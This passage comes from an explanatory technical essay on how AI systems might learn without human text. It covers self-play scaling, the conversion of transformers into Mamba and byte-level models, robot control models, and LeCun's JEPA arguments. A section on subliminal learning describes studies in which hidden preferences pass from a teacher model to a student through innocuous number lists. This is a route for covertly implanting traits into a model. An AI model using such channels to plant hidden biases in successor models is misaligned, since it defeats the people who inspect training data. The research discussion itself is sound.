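C is the compute, E is the floor that the loss approaches, A sets how far above the floor it starts, and α sets how fast it falls. For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times the compute removed about 25% of the remaining gap to the floor. Published values of α for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099, which means ten times the compute removes about 10% to 20% of the gap.

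That comparison concerns how quickly each kind of model approaches its own floor, and the floor for self-play is much higher. The small learner's score of 5.34 bits per byte is poor, since a predictor that used only the frequency of each character in English would score between 4.5 and 5. Llama-3.1-8B, which is thousands of times larger and trained on human text, scored 0.855 on the texts used in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). The two models were tested on different texts, but that difference alone would not explain such a large gap.

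Some of the improvement also requires no knowledge of genes. The DNA dataset uses only eight symbols, and a model can cut its loss from 8 bits to 3 by detecting this from the sequence it is given, with no further training. This is a useful skill for handling unfamiliar data, but it is little evidence of what the model knows about biology.

This skill, known as in-context learning, also appeared in harder tests. Cowsik and colleagues gave the learner a series of solved examples and then an unsolved one, without changing its weights. With enough examples, it reached almost 100% accuracy at reversing strings, looking up pairs in a list, and tracking a stack, where the last item in is the first out. It also partly learned to add two numbers. After about four examples, it began to get the lower half of the answer's binary digits right, and after about eight, the upper half too.

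They compared self-play with two kinds of training data that don't adapt to the learner. One was random programs in the same language. The loss fell much more slowly with these, and the resulting models showed little in-context learning. This is probably because good programs are rare. None of 164 million random programs printed a Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence. The generator had found all four by round 512, after roughly half a million new programs.

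The other comparison was with artificial grammars, which are sets of rules that build sequences with parts nested inside other parts, like clauses in a sentence. Grammars did better on text and code, while self-play did better on images, music, audio and speech. Grammar-trained models were good at looking up pairs but weak at most of the other in-context tasks. So a person who knows that language is nested can write a short program to train a model on this structure more efficiently than an open-ended search does. This method uses no human text, but it depends on a person's knowledge of how text is structured.

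The experiments have serious limits. The largest models had fewer than 25 million weights, about a sixtieth as many as GPT-2, and nobody knows whether the trend continues at useful sizes. The term "zero data" is also slightly generous, because Cowsik and colleagues chose the learning rates and some other settings by checking the loss on web text and DNA, and added ten shortcuts to the programming language based on patterns that human programmers often use. These choices pass on some information, though far less than training on text would.

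Some evidence suggests that self-play could reduce the amount of real data a model needs, even if it can't replace that data. When a network trained through self-play was then trained on recorded sounds, it levelled off after 320 million tokens, compared with 496 million for an identical network that started from random weights. On images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The two networks ended with nearly the same loss, so self-play mainly made later training faster and did little to improve the final result. The comparison also leaves out the compute used for self-play.

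### Universal structure and contingent information

To explain these results, Cowsik and colleagues divide what a model learns from data into two parts. Universal structure is the set of regularities that many sources of data share, such as repetition, counting and nesting. Contingent information consists of facts about one particular world, language or history. They then write the loss as a sum:

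L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

E is again a floor for every model, because some of the data is unpredictable. N is the number of weights in the model, D_c is the amount of contingent information it has learned from, and D_u is the amount of universal structure. The remaining letters are constants. The terms containing N, D_c and D_u shrink as those quantities grow.

Ordinary pretraining increases both D_c and D_u, because a page of text contains both, whereas self-play can increase only D_u. The contingent term would be infinite for a model with no contingent information, so for self-play Cowsik and colleagues replace it with a constant that depends on the dataset.

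Suppose, for illustration, that the floor is 0.6 bits per byte, the model's limited size adds 0.2, missing contingent information adds 2.5, and missing universal structure initially adds 2.0. This last amount falls to a tenth of its previous value each time the supply of universal structure grows a thousandfold.

| Supply of universal structure | Loss from missing universal structure | Total loss |
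|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 3.32 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.002 | 3.302 |

The first thousandfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 1.8 bits, the second by 0.18 and the third by less than 0.02. Compute alone can never bring the loss below 3.3 bits. If the developer stopped after the first increase and added enough real text to cut the contingent term from 2.5 bits to 0.25, the loss would drop to 1.25.

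Models with a training cut-off date give a rough idea of how much contingent information improves prediction. *A Language Model from 1913* introduces TypewriterLM, a model trained on text from no later than 1913. Its loss was 1.235 bits per byte on text from before its cut-off and 1.604 on later text, or 30% more. Across the ten models in the comparison, with cut-offs from 1875 to 2023, the increase ranged from 19% to 42%. TypewriterLM had already learned English and whatever universal structure it could from books, but it had no information about later events such as the First World War, and running more programs would not supply it. Later text also differs in style and subject, so missing facts don't account for the whole increase.

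It is still unclear how much of pretraining's benefit comes from universal structure. Cowsik and colleagues note that loss falls about as fast with self-play as with real data, and cautiously infer that universal structure could account for an important part of what models gain from more text. This evidence is weak because two curves can fall at the same rate for different reasons, and they proposed the formula to explain their existing results and have not yet tested it on new ones. A model with 25 million weights is also still learning the basics, where universal structure probably matters most.

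The two parts are mixed together even in simple cases. To predict where Maya will look for her chocolate, a model has to handle an outdated record. Computation could plausibly teach this, because programs also contain outdated records, such as the copied Python lists that Sahin and colleagues used. But computation alone will not teach a model that people keep chocolate in drawers or that "hungry" relates to food, however long the programs run.

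A later system may need human text to learn universal structure only for practical reasons, and may need it less as compute gets cheaper. To learn contingent facts, it must have some contact with the world, though not always through people. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI systems could overcome a shortage of good data by learning from their own interactions, both in simulations and in the real world. A simulation, however, contains only the facts its builders put into it. A robot with a camera could learn that dropped cups break, but it would have to consult human records or the people themselves to learn what happened in 1914, what a contract means or what Maya wants for dinner.

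## Moving learned knowledge into a different architecture

Existing language models contain much of this contingent information. A later system with a different architecture could get it from them instead of from people if developers can transfer it. Most large models are transformers, so their knowledge is in practice "locked to their architecture" (Chattopadhyay, Nunez et al., 2026, *Priming*). Developers can transfer it by copying weights, training the new network to match the old one, or having the old model write text for the new one to learn from. Most conversions combine at least two of these methods.

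### Copying, matching and writing

Weights can be copied between the parts that two designs share. A transformer and a Mamba network mix information between tokens differently, but both can use the same table that turns tokens into lists of numbers and the same small networks that process each position separately. Some attention weights can be reused too. An attention layer has three sets of weights, which turn each token into a query (what to look for), a key (what an earlier token matches on) and a value (what it passes on). In *The Mamba in the Llama*, Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) identified three sets of weights in Mamba with similar roles and initialized them with the transformer's weights.

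Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs or internal states of an old one, the teacher. A language model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score zᵥ, then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(zᵥ/τ) / Σ exp(zᵤ/τ)

The sum covers every token u in the vocabulary, and τ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 gives the model's normal probabilities, and a higher one evens them out. The usual loss, based on work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2015, compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's at the same temperature:

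L = τ² · Σ p_T(v) · ln [p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

The loss is zero if the two sets of probabilities match. The factor τ² keeps a high temperature from weakening the training signal.

Suppose a teacher and a student model are predicting the next word of "Maya comes home hungry and goes straight to the…". The teacher gives "drawer" 0.90, "cupboard" 0.09 and "piano" 0.01, while the student gives them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. If the text continues with "drawer", both models get the same ordinary pretraining loss, about 0.11, however they divide the other 10%. The distillation loss at a temperature of 1 is 0.037, because the student gives "piano" the same probability as "cupboard". At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, and the student's become 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. The loss, multiplied as usual by the square of the temperature, rises to 0.16. A higher temperature therefore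 puts more weight on the teacher's probabilities for unlikely words.

With model-written text, the student trains on the teacher's stories, answers or worked solutions just as it would on human text. The two networks need nothing else in common as long as the student can read the text. However, the student gets much less information at each position, because it sees only the token the teacher chose instead of a probability for every token in the vocabulary (50,304 in the small research model Pythia). Genewein and colleagues think AI systems are plausibly already creating better training data for their successors. As with any synthetic data, training indiscriminately on model-written text over several generations would lose rarer content.

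### Replacing attention

In *Transformers to SSMs*, Bick, Li and colleagues (2024) converted Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion weights, into a form of Mamba. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a fixed-size summary of the text forward from token to token. Their method, MOHAWK, first trains each Mamba layer to mix tokens in the same proportions as the attention layer it replaces, then to produce the same output. Finally, it copies the rest of the transformer's weights and trains the whole network to match the transformer's predictions.

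The conversion used 3 billion tokens, compared with 150 billion for training Phi-1.5. The new model, Phi-Mamba, averaged 62.6% on six language and common-sense tests. Phi-1.5 scored 64.9%, and the best similar-sized model trained from random weights scored 59.7% after 315 billion tokens.

Matching the internal layers made a large difference. When Bick and colleagues copied the weights but trained only on the final predictions, the average score was 54.5%, compared with 62.7% when they used all three stages and the same number of tokens. They also converted Phi-1.5 into itself, starting the new attention layers from random weights. Training only on the final predictions gave 59.9%, while all three stages recovered the full 64.9%. Some of the drop in score after a conversion can therefore come from the training method rather than the new design.

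Wang and colleagues worked with larger models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They replaced attention layers in stages until a quarter remained, producing hybrids. After training on 20 billion tokens, the hybrids matched the originals on standard chat tests. On several other tests, they did as well as or better than models of similar size trained from scratch on at least 1.2 trillion tokens.

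Later work extended these methods. *Thinking Slow, Fast* (2025) used 8 billion tokens to distill small mathematics models into hybrids, and found that the choice of training data strongly affected the resulting models' abilities. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) split the conversion into two steps, first training a simplified form of attention to imitate the original, then turning that into Mamba.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues converted transformers with 8 billion and 32 billion weights into hybrids. The 8-billion-weight hybrids were trained on fewer than 150 billion tokens, under 0.5% of the 36 trillion used to pretrain the original Qwen3 model. The larger hybrid beat its original by an average of 3.8 percentage points on reasoning tests. Most of that gain probably came from the extra training, because the original transformer finished within about 1% of the hybrid when it got the same training.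 The hybrid needed roughly half the memory to run, which is the main reason to convert a model.

Conversion takes somewhat more compute than these token counts suggest. In distillation, the teacher has to run alongside the student, which adds compute for each token. More importantly, conversion takes little compute only if someone has already pretrained the teacher.

### Why exact recall suffers

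A converted model can do well on short questions and still fail to find a phone number 20 pages back. Standard attention stores a separate key and value for every earlier token, so it can go back to any of them. Linear attention, the simplest relative of Mamba, adds them all into one table of fixed size:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀvₜ

Here kₜ and vₜ are the key and value of the current token, and the layer reads the table by multiplying it by a query. Suppose each key is a pair of numbers and each value is a single number. The layer stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1). A query of (1, 0) returns 1 × 5 + 0 × 7 = 5, which is correct. Then the layer stores 10 under (0.6, 0.8), and the same query returns 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 11.

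The third entry had to interfere with at least one of the others, because a flat surface can have only two directions at right angles to each other. Keys with 128 numbers allow 128 entries without interference, but a long document has tens of thousands of tokens. Newer layers such as Gated DeltaNet gradually erase old entries and overwrite outdated ones. This makes better use of the memory but doesn't enlarge it, and the layer still has to select what to keep before the question arrives.

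*On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from conversion by hiding facts in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The original transformers found nearly all of them. The best earlier conversion kept 68% of its original's accuracy, and the worst kept almost none. Errors also build up when a converted model writes a long answer, because one wrong token changes the stored summary, which affects every later prediction. A model trained only on text it didn't generate isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes.

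The solution was to keep every fourth attention layer and let the student write its own text while the teacher graded each token. Training on text written by the teacher was a poor substitute for this feedback on the student's own errors. After 400 million tokens with the feedback, the student solved 33.3% of problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 17.5% after the same amount of training on the teacher's text and 17.1% on existing text.

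After 3 billion tokens of training in total, two converted models fully matched their originals at finding hidden facts, but conversion still hurt harder reasoning. The converted Qwen3-4B solved 40.4% of problems from the 2025 AIME, compared with 63.7% for the original. The converted model kept 87% of the original's performance on common-sense tests.

Which attention layers remain also matters, since only they can look back at the whole text. In *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested different combinations of layers while the weights adapted to them. This improved the average score on a long-context test by 2.4 points over their previous method, which chose the layers with the weights frozen. Conversion may also weaken what a model learned after pretraining. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) warns that its method may reduce instruction-following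 and alignment behaviour because it trains on ordinary web text, and calls this a common shortcoming of such conversions.

### Changing the task or the alphabet

A diffusion language model fills in hidden words throughout a passage over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. Dream 7B started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model, and LLaDA 2.0 was also converted from existing left-to-right models. Both are still transformers, but attention can now use later words as well as earlier ones. The old weights can still be useful after this change because both tasks require the network to predict missing words from the words it is given.

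Byte-level models read and write bytes instead of tokens. In English text, a byte is a single letter. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion weights, into a byte-level model. They kept the main transformer and added small networks before it to group bytes into chunks and after it to turn its output back into bytes.

Ordinary distillation doesn't work here because the teacher gives a probability for "drawer" as a whole, while the student gives one for each letter. Minixhofer and colleagues multiplied the letters' probabilities together. If the student gives "d" a probability of 0.85, and gives 0.99 to each later letter and to the chunk ending after the last one, the product is about 0.80. Training can then compare this number with the teacher's. They used a temperature of 5 for the comparison.

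The two networks also have to divide the text in the same places. A tokenizer can use the whole text, so it can divide "flowerbed" after the "r" and still keep "flowers" in one piece. A byte model that uses only the letters so far has the same input for both words when it reaches the "r", so it has to divide both there or neither. Minixhofer and colleagues let their byte model also use the next byte when processing a prompt, and it then matched over 99% of the tokenizer's boundaries.

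Minixhofer and colleagues trained Bolmo's new parts on 9.8 billion tokens with the transformer frozen, then trained the whole network on 39.3 billion. Bolmo did slightly better than Olmo 3 on code and much better on questions about spelling, for which it had some special training data. It did worse on mathematics, but they attribute most of the remaining gap to the extra training, which also lowered the scores of an unconverted Olmo 3.

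They then took a version of Olmo 3 that had been trained further to follow instructions, subtracted the weights of the base version, and added the difference to Bolmo's transformer. Without any further training, Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, compared with 66.9% for the instruction-trained Olmo 3. Bolmo's transformer was evidently still similar enough to Olmo 3's for skills to transfer this way, although the method doesn't work for every model.

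In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) used about 125 billion bytes of text to convert Llama and Qwen models into byte-level models, which kept over 92% of the originals' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Learning the boundaries and the teacher's predictions at the same time made training unstable, so the models learned them one after the other. Conversion doesn't have to limit what the student can learn. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) compared distilled models with about a billion weights and found that byte models began behind token models but overtook them with enough compute.

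| Conversion | Data used | Test | Original | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 to Mamba (Bick and colleagues) | 3 billion tokens | Six language tests | 64.9 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-4B to a hybrid (Raje and colleagues) | 3 billion tokens | Mathematics | 81.1 | 67.6 |
| MiMo-7B to a hybrid (Raje and colleagues) | 3 billion tokens | Mathematics | 77.3 | 72.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B to bytes (Minixhofer and colleagues) | 49 billion tokens | Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 |
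| Olmo 3 7B to bytes (Minixhofer and colleagues) | 49 billion tokens | Science questions | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B to bytes (Bao and colleagues) | 125 billion bytes | MMLU | 56.0 | 51.8 |

The mathematics tests differ between studies, so only the scores within a row are comparable.

### Subliminal learning

A model's outputs can pass on traits that don't appear in their content. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a language model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. When they trained a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, it started to prefer owls too. This effect, which they named subliminal learning, didn't occur in their tests when the two models had unrelated starting weights.

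A simple network that just multiplies an input x by its weights helps explain the result. Suppose the teacher differs from the student only by a change Δ to its weights that makes it favour owls. Training the student to match the teacher's output on x moves the student's weights by an amount proportional to (x·Δ)x. The dot product of this movement and Δ is proportional to (x·Δ)², which is never negative. Almost any input therefore moves the student somewhat towards the teacher, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. If the two networks start from different weights, much of the gap between their outputs is unrelated to owls, so this argument no longer applies.

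More recent experiments suggest that shared starting weights help a lot but aren't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on numbers from teacher models that favoured a particular animal. They counted the students that gave that animal a higher probability than any student of an unbiased teacher did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
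|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two transformers of different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

Part of the signal was simply how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies as in the teacher's output. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect between identical models in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

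The pattern changed when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of the numbers it generated. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and identical models had no consistent advantage. But the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear" at every position, even in text that never mentions bears. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a version of the loss that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost none of the preference passed from the smaller Pythia model to a larger one, but some still passed between identical models.

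*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a compatible explanation. A preference corresponds roughly to a direction in a network's activations, and shifting a model's activations in that direction helps it predict its own biased output. Directions taken from one model were less reliable for predicting another model's output.

The size of the effect also depends on how the student trains. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. Its student models named the cat as their favourite animal 87% of the time with the smallest add-on and 3% of the time when all the weights could change, but with far more data, training all the weights passed on the preference too. The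 paper also reports weak transfer between different base models. Preferences pass between model families more easily when the student trains on ordinary written answers instead of numbers, apparently because the answers keep faint traces of meaning that filters miss.

A successor with a new design would therefore learn what a language model's outputs express, but probably little of what is specific to that model's weights. It would be less likely to pick up hidden biases, but it would also miss any knowledge that never appeared in the model's answers or probabilities. The evidence for this comes mostly from small models and trivial preferences, so larger systems may behave differently.

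### Where transfer gets hard

Different inputs and outputs are a problem even within text, as the byte models show. That problem was manageable because letters form words, so the two networks' predictions could be matched on the same words. A robot's motor commands don't form words, so a language model has no probabilities for them, though developers can add new outputs to its network and train those on robot data.

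Learning during use is harder to transfer because language models don't do it, so a student can copy what the teacher knows but not a way to update it. A system that kept learning could start from copied weights, but its learning method would have to come from somewhere else, and new learning might erase what it had inherited. The compounding errors that Raje and colleagues found in a temporary summary could be worse in a system where mistakes permanently change the weights.

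Transfer is also difficult when the new system's training objective gives it no internal states that correspond to the teacher's. MOHAWK relied on pairing each new layer with an attention layer that did the same job. An agent that learned to estimate future rewards, or a network whose signals flow in loops, as in the brain, might have no such pairs. Developers could still train such a system to match a language model's answers, but Bick and colleagues lost about eight points that way, even after copying most of the weights.

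### From Mamba to something much more different

Every converted model here is still a language model, and most of its network is unchanged. In Phi-Mamba, the small networks that process each position could stay frozen during the last stage without much loss, which left over half the weights as the transformer had learned them. Researchers suspect that these networks hold much of a model's knowledge, which would mean the conversions mostly kept that knowledge and replaced other parts of the model.

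These results are strong evidence that a model can drop standard attention and still keep what a transformer learned. They also give developers of similar designs a good reason to start from a language model, which cut the training data needed by a factor of 50 or more in the best-documented cases. Starting from one isn't strictly necessary, since companies such as NVIDIA have also trained hybrids from scratch, though still on largely human text.

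Copying weights and matching internal states would probably not work for a design that shares no layers with a transformer. Distillation would still be possible wherever both systems could assign probabilities to the same things. Training on text generated by the language model would work for the widest range of designs, because any system that can learn from human writing can also learn from a language model's. But the new system would first have to learn to read, and it would acquire the model's knowledge much more slowly than Phi-Mamba did.

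## Robots and world models

Robotics companies already transfer language models' knowledge to systems that output movements instead of words. Most of them keep the language model's weights and train the network further on recordings of people operating robots. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks language models are the wrong starting point and that AI should learn about the physical world mainly from video.

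### How a language model moves an arm

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs commands for a robot's motors. Developers usually build a VLA from a vision-language model, a language model with an added image encoder. The encoder cuts each image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, in the same form as the lists that represent words, so the language model can process patches and words together.

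Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) was an early and influential VLA. The network it started from could output only tokens, so its developers wrote movements as tokens. They divided the range of each movement into 256 equal steps and gave each step its own token. Suppose a robot's hand can move up to 10 cm either way along one axis. Each step then covers about 0.08 cm, and a movement of +2 cm falls in step 153, counting from zero. The network learns to output that step's token using the same cross-entropy loss it used for text.

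DeepMind trained RT-2 on about 130,000 demonstrations, which people recorded by steering 13 robots over 17 months. The company also included web images and text in the training to preserve what the network had already learned. When someone asked for the extinct animal, RT-2 picked up a toy dinosaur, using a connection it had learned from the web rather than from the robot demonstrations.

Producing tokens one at a time is slow, and the largest RT-2 model managed only one to three commands a second. The start-up Physical Intelligence took a different approach with π0, released in October 2024. Its network outputs continuous movements by a method called flow matching, which trains it to turn random noise into a movement that a person made:

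L = ‖v(A_τ, o, τ) − (A − ε)‖², where A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

A is the person's movement, ε is the noise, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how the two are mixed. The network's output v depends on this mixture and on o, which stands for the images, the instruction and the robot's position. If the right movement is 2 cm and the noise is −1 cm, the network should output the difference, +3 cm. To use the network, the robot's software starts from the noise and takes ten steps, each a tenth of the predicted change, to reach 2 cm.

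Flow matching also avoids the problem of averaging different movements. If people reach around a vase on the left half the time and on the right the other half, a network trained to output the average movement would hit the vase. With flow matching, some random starting points lead left and others lead right.

π0 started from the weights of PaliGemma, a Google vision-language model with about 3 billion weights. Physical Intelligence added a smaller network for movements and trained the whole on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. The people who supply such data have a laborious job. The designer of a set of challenge tasks for humanoids, interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, explained that somebody operates the robot remotely through a task hundreds of times before a model can learn it. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut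 butter to require a sense of touch, but Physical Intelligence's robots learned both from vision alone, with more demonstrations.

Google's newest VLA is Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced in November (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the model's success rate on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box, was 30% to 100% higher than the previous baseline's, depending on the type of task. The article also describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot sorted metal brackets with 96% success. Google didn't disclose the number of attempts. In the trial, one model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

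### Experiments without the language pretraining

Companies start from language models, but that doesn't prove they need to. The RT-2 developers tested this by training a version with 5 billion weights from random initialization, using only the robot data. They compared its success rate on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms with those of pretrained versions.

| Starting point and training | Weights | Average success in unfamiliar conditions |
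|---|---|---|
| Random weights, robot data only | 5 billion | 9% |
| Pretrained, then robot data only | 5 billion | 42% |
| Pretrained, then robot and web data | 5 billion | 44% |
| Pretrained, then robot data only | 55 billion | 52% |
| Pretrained, then robot and web data | 55 billion | 63% |

The gap between 9% and 42% probably overstates how much pretraining helps. Five billion weights are far too many for 130,000 demonstrations, so the network trained from scratch could memorise them without learning much that carried over to new situations. RT-1, an earlier Google model with only 35 million weights and no large language model, scored 32% in a similar comparison, against 62% for RT-2. RT-1 and RT-2 did about equally well on tasks from the training data. The pretrained networks had also learned from web images as well as text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came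 from language.

JEPA Dots, a small robot model from December 2026 with about 39 million weights, comes closer to replacing only the language model. A small image network processes the camera pictures, and MiniLM, a small text encoder with frozen weights, turns the instruction into numbers. On 40 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a standard benchmark, JEPA Dots succeeded 84.9% of the time, compared with 82.8% for SmolVLA-240M and 78.7% for NanoVLA-S, both small VLAs, according to 智东西's *智澄AI联合清华、斯坦福发布世界模型，参数仅3910万* (2026).

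JEPA Dots predicts the results of actions from the images and the robot's position. It uses the instruction only to choose the action, because a network that mixes words into its representation of the scene may predict different results for the same action when the instruction changes. For example, if the robot's hand closes on a red cup, what happens next is the same whether the robot was told to take that cup or a blue one beside it.

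This is good evidence that a robot can follow simple instructions without a large language model, but weak evidence about anything broader. JEPA Dots had trained on all 40 tasks, whereas pretraining helped RT-2 mainly in conditions it hadn't seen. The two VLAs were also small, and π0 scores about 94% on the same benchmark. MiniLM is a small language network that Microsoft distilled from a larger one, so JEPA Dots still depends on human text for the meaning of words like "cup".

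### General language models as robot drivers

Since September 2026, general-purpose language models have overtaken dedicated robot models in some tests. The language models look at camera images, write code that moves the robot, check the result and try again, rather than outputting motor commands directly. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and got a convincing painting of the Golden Gate Bridge after five attempts.

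Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gives the most detailed results for a humanoid. In a simulator, each model controlled a Unitree G1, a robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, on ten tasks. The model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

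Success varied by task. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The piano and the abacus suit a language model because the hard part is working out the answer. Handling a soft, shapeless shirt with fingers is closer to what robotics researchers find hard.

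Astra had some success with soft objects in a separate test on real robots. The company XDOF gave it a two-armed robot and 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Its average success rate was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, as 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports. It spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one index, in which language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Astra is favored about 100 to 1 to outscore π0 on the same benchmark, but it is slow and expensive. In one benchmark that uses real robots, the top language model fully completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task took about half an hour and $115 of computation. A robot also can't catch a falling glass if it has to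 wait for a remote server to respond.

Playground's explanation for the latest jump is that the labs have trained their models specifically for robots, though it can't confirm this from public results. Models that are good at coding are usually good at controlling robots too, but Astra's rating is 382 points above what its coding scores predict, which in this index means about nine times the odds. If Playground is right, some of Astra's skill comes from robot data rather than text, so these results don't show that reading about the world is enough to act in it.

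The results also depend on how directly the language model controls the motors. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints themselves, and do much better when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move. The language model then interprets the instruction and plans the task, while the controller handles balance and coordination.

### LeCun's argument

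LeCun accepts that language models are useful but thinks they can't lead to human-level intelligence. He wants AI to have a world model, which he defines as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). He argues that text describes the world in too little detail to teach this, and that the method that works for text doesn't work for vision.

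His technical objection starts with the difficulty of predicting video the way a language model predicts text. A language model can give a probability to every token because its vocabulary has perhaps 100,000 of them. But even a small colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, and no network could give a separate probability to every possible frame.

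A network could instead predict the pixels directly, but this would have the same problem as with the vase. Suppose a white ball on a black floor is equally likely to roll left or right. A network trained to minimize squared error should predict the average of the two outcomes, a picture of two grey balls. LeCun also thinks most pixels aren't worth predicting. A driver needs to know where the car in front is going, not how each leaf on the roadside trees will move. In a September 2026 talk, covered in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he called predicting pixels a false problem.

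I don't need a list of every possible frame to predict video well, however, and neither does a network.

Modern video generators use methods similar to flow matching, which produce one sharp possible future instead of a blurred average. Language models also read images without trouble, as Astra's results show. LeCun's objection is stronger as a claim about computing time. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that one of his group's systems needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, while planning by generating pixels takes about four minutes under comparable conditions.

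LeCun's other argument compares the data that reach a child with the data that train a language model. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports him making it again in July. In the version from his recent talks, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying roughly one byte a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

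A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. By this count, the child has taken in only slightly more data than the model. In early 2024, LeCun estimated that the child had taken in about 50 times as much, because he assumed ten bytes a second per fibre and a much smaller training set. The ratio depends heavily on the data rate per fibre, which nobody knows well, and training sets have kept growing. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, come to 1.44 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which is more than the child's total.

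Raw bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By this arithmetic, a child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes, more than the text of several thousand novels. LeCun replies that such repetition is useful because a network can only learn to predict data that have some regularity. But children born blind receive almost nothing through the optic nerve and still learn to talk, reason and find their way around, with the help of touch and hearing.

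His more convincing argument is that text seldom records things like how hard to grip an egg or how a towel folds, because readers already know them. A system could read every book and still lack this information. This argument hardly depends on how many bytes of data the system gets.

### Predicting states instead of pixels

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder network turns each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. A second network, the predictor, then predicts the embedding of the next observation and never has to produce a picture. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the loss for a version that includes a robot's actions:

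L = ‖P(E(oₖ), g(aₖ)) − E(oₖ₊₁)‖² + λR(E)

Here oₖ is the current observation, aₖ is the action, and g turns the action into a form the network can use. E is the encoder and P is the predictor. The first term is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the actual one, averaged over the training data.

To see why this favours useful information, imagine an encoder that outputs two numbers, one for a cup's position and one for the state of some leaves outside the window. The cup moves only when the robot pushes it, so the predictor can predict its position. The leaves' number is randomly either −1 or +1, so the predictor's best guess is 0, with a squared error of 1 every time. If the encoder ignores the leaves, that error disappears.

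By the same logic, the encoder could leave out the cup too. If it outputs the same numbers for every observation, the predictor is always right and the system has learned nothing, a failure known as collapse. The term R(E) penalises embeddings that don't vary enough, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As *MJEPA* (2026) describes, the video versions instead prevent collapse by using a second encoder to produce the targets. Training doesn't adjust this encoder directly, and its weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's.

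A robot can plan with such a model by comparing embeddings. It encodes a picture of the goal, uses the predictor to estimate the results of many action sequences, and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It then carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

### V-JEPA 2 and AMI Labs

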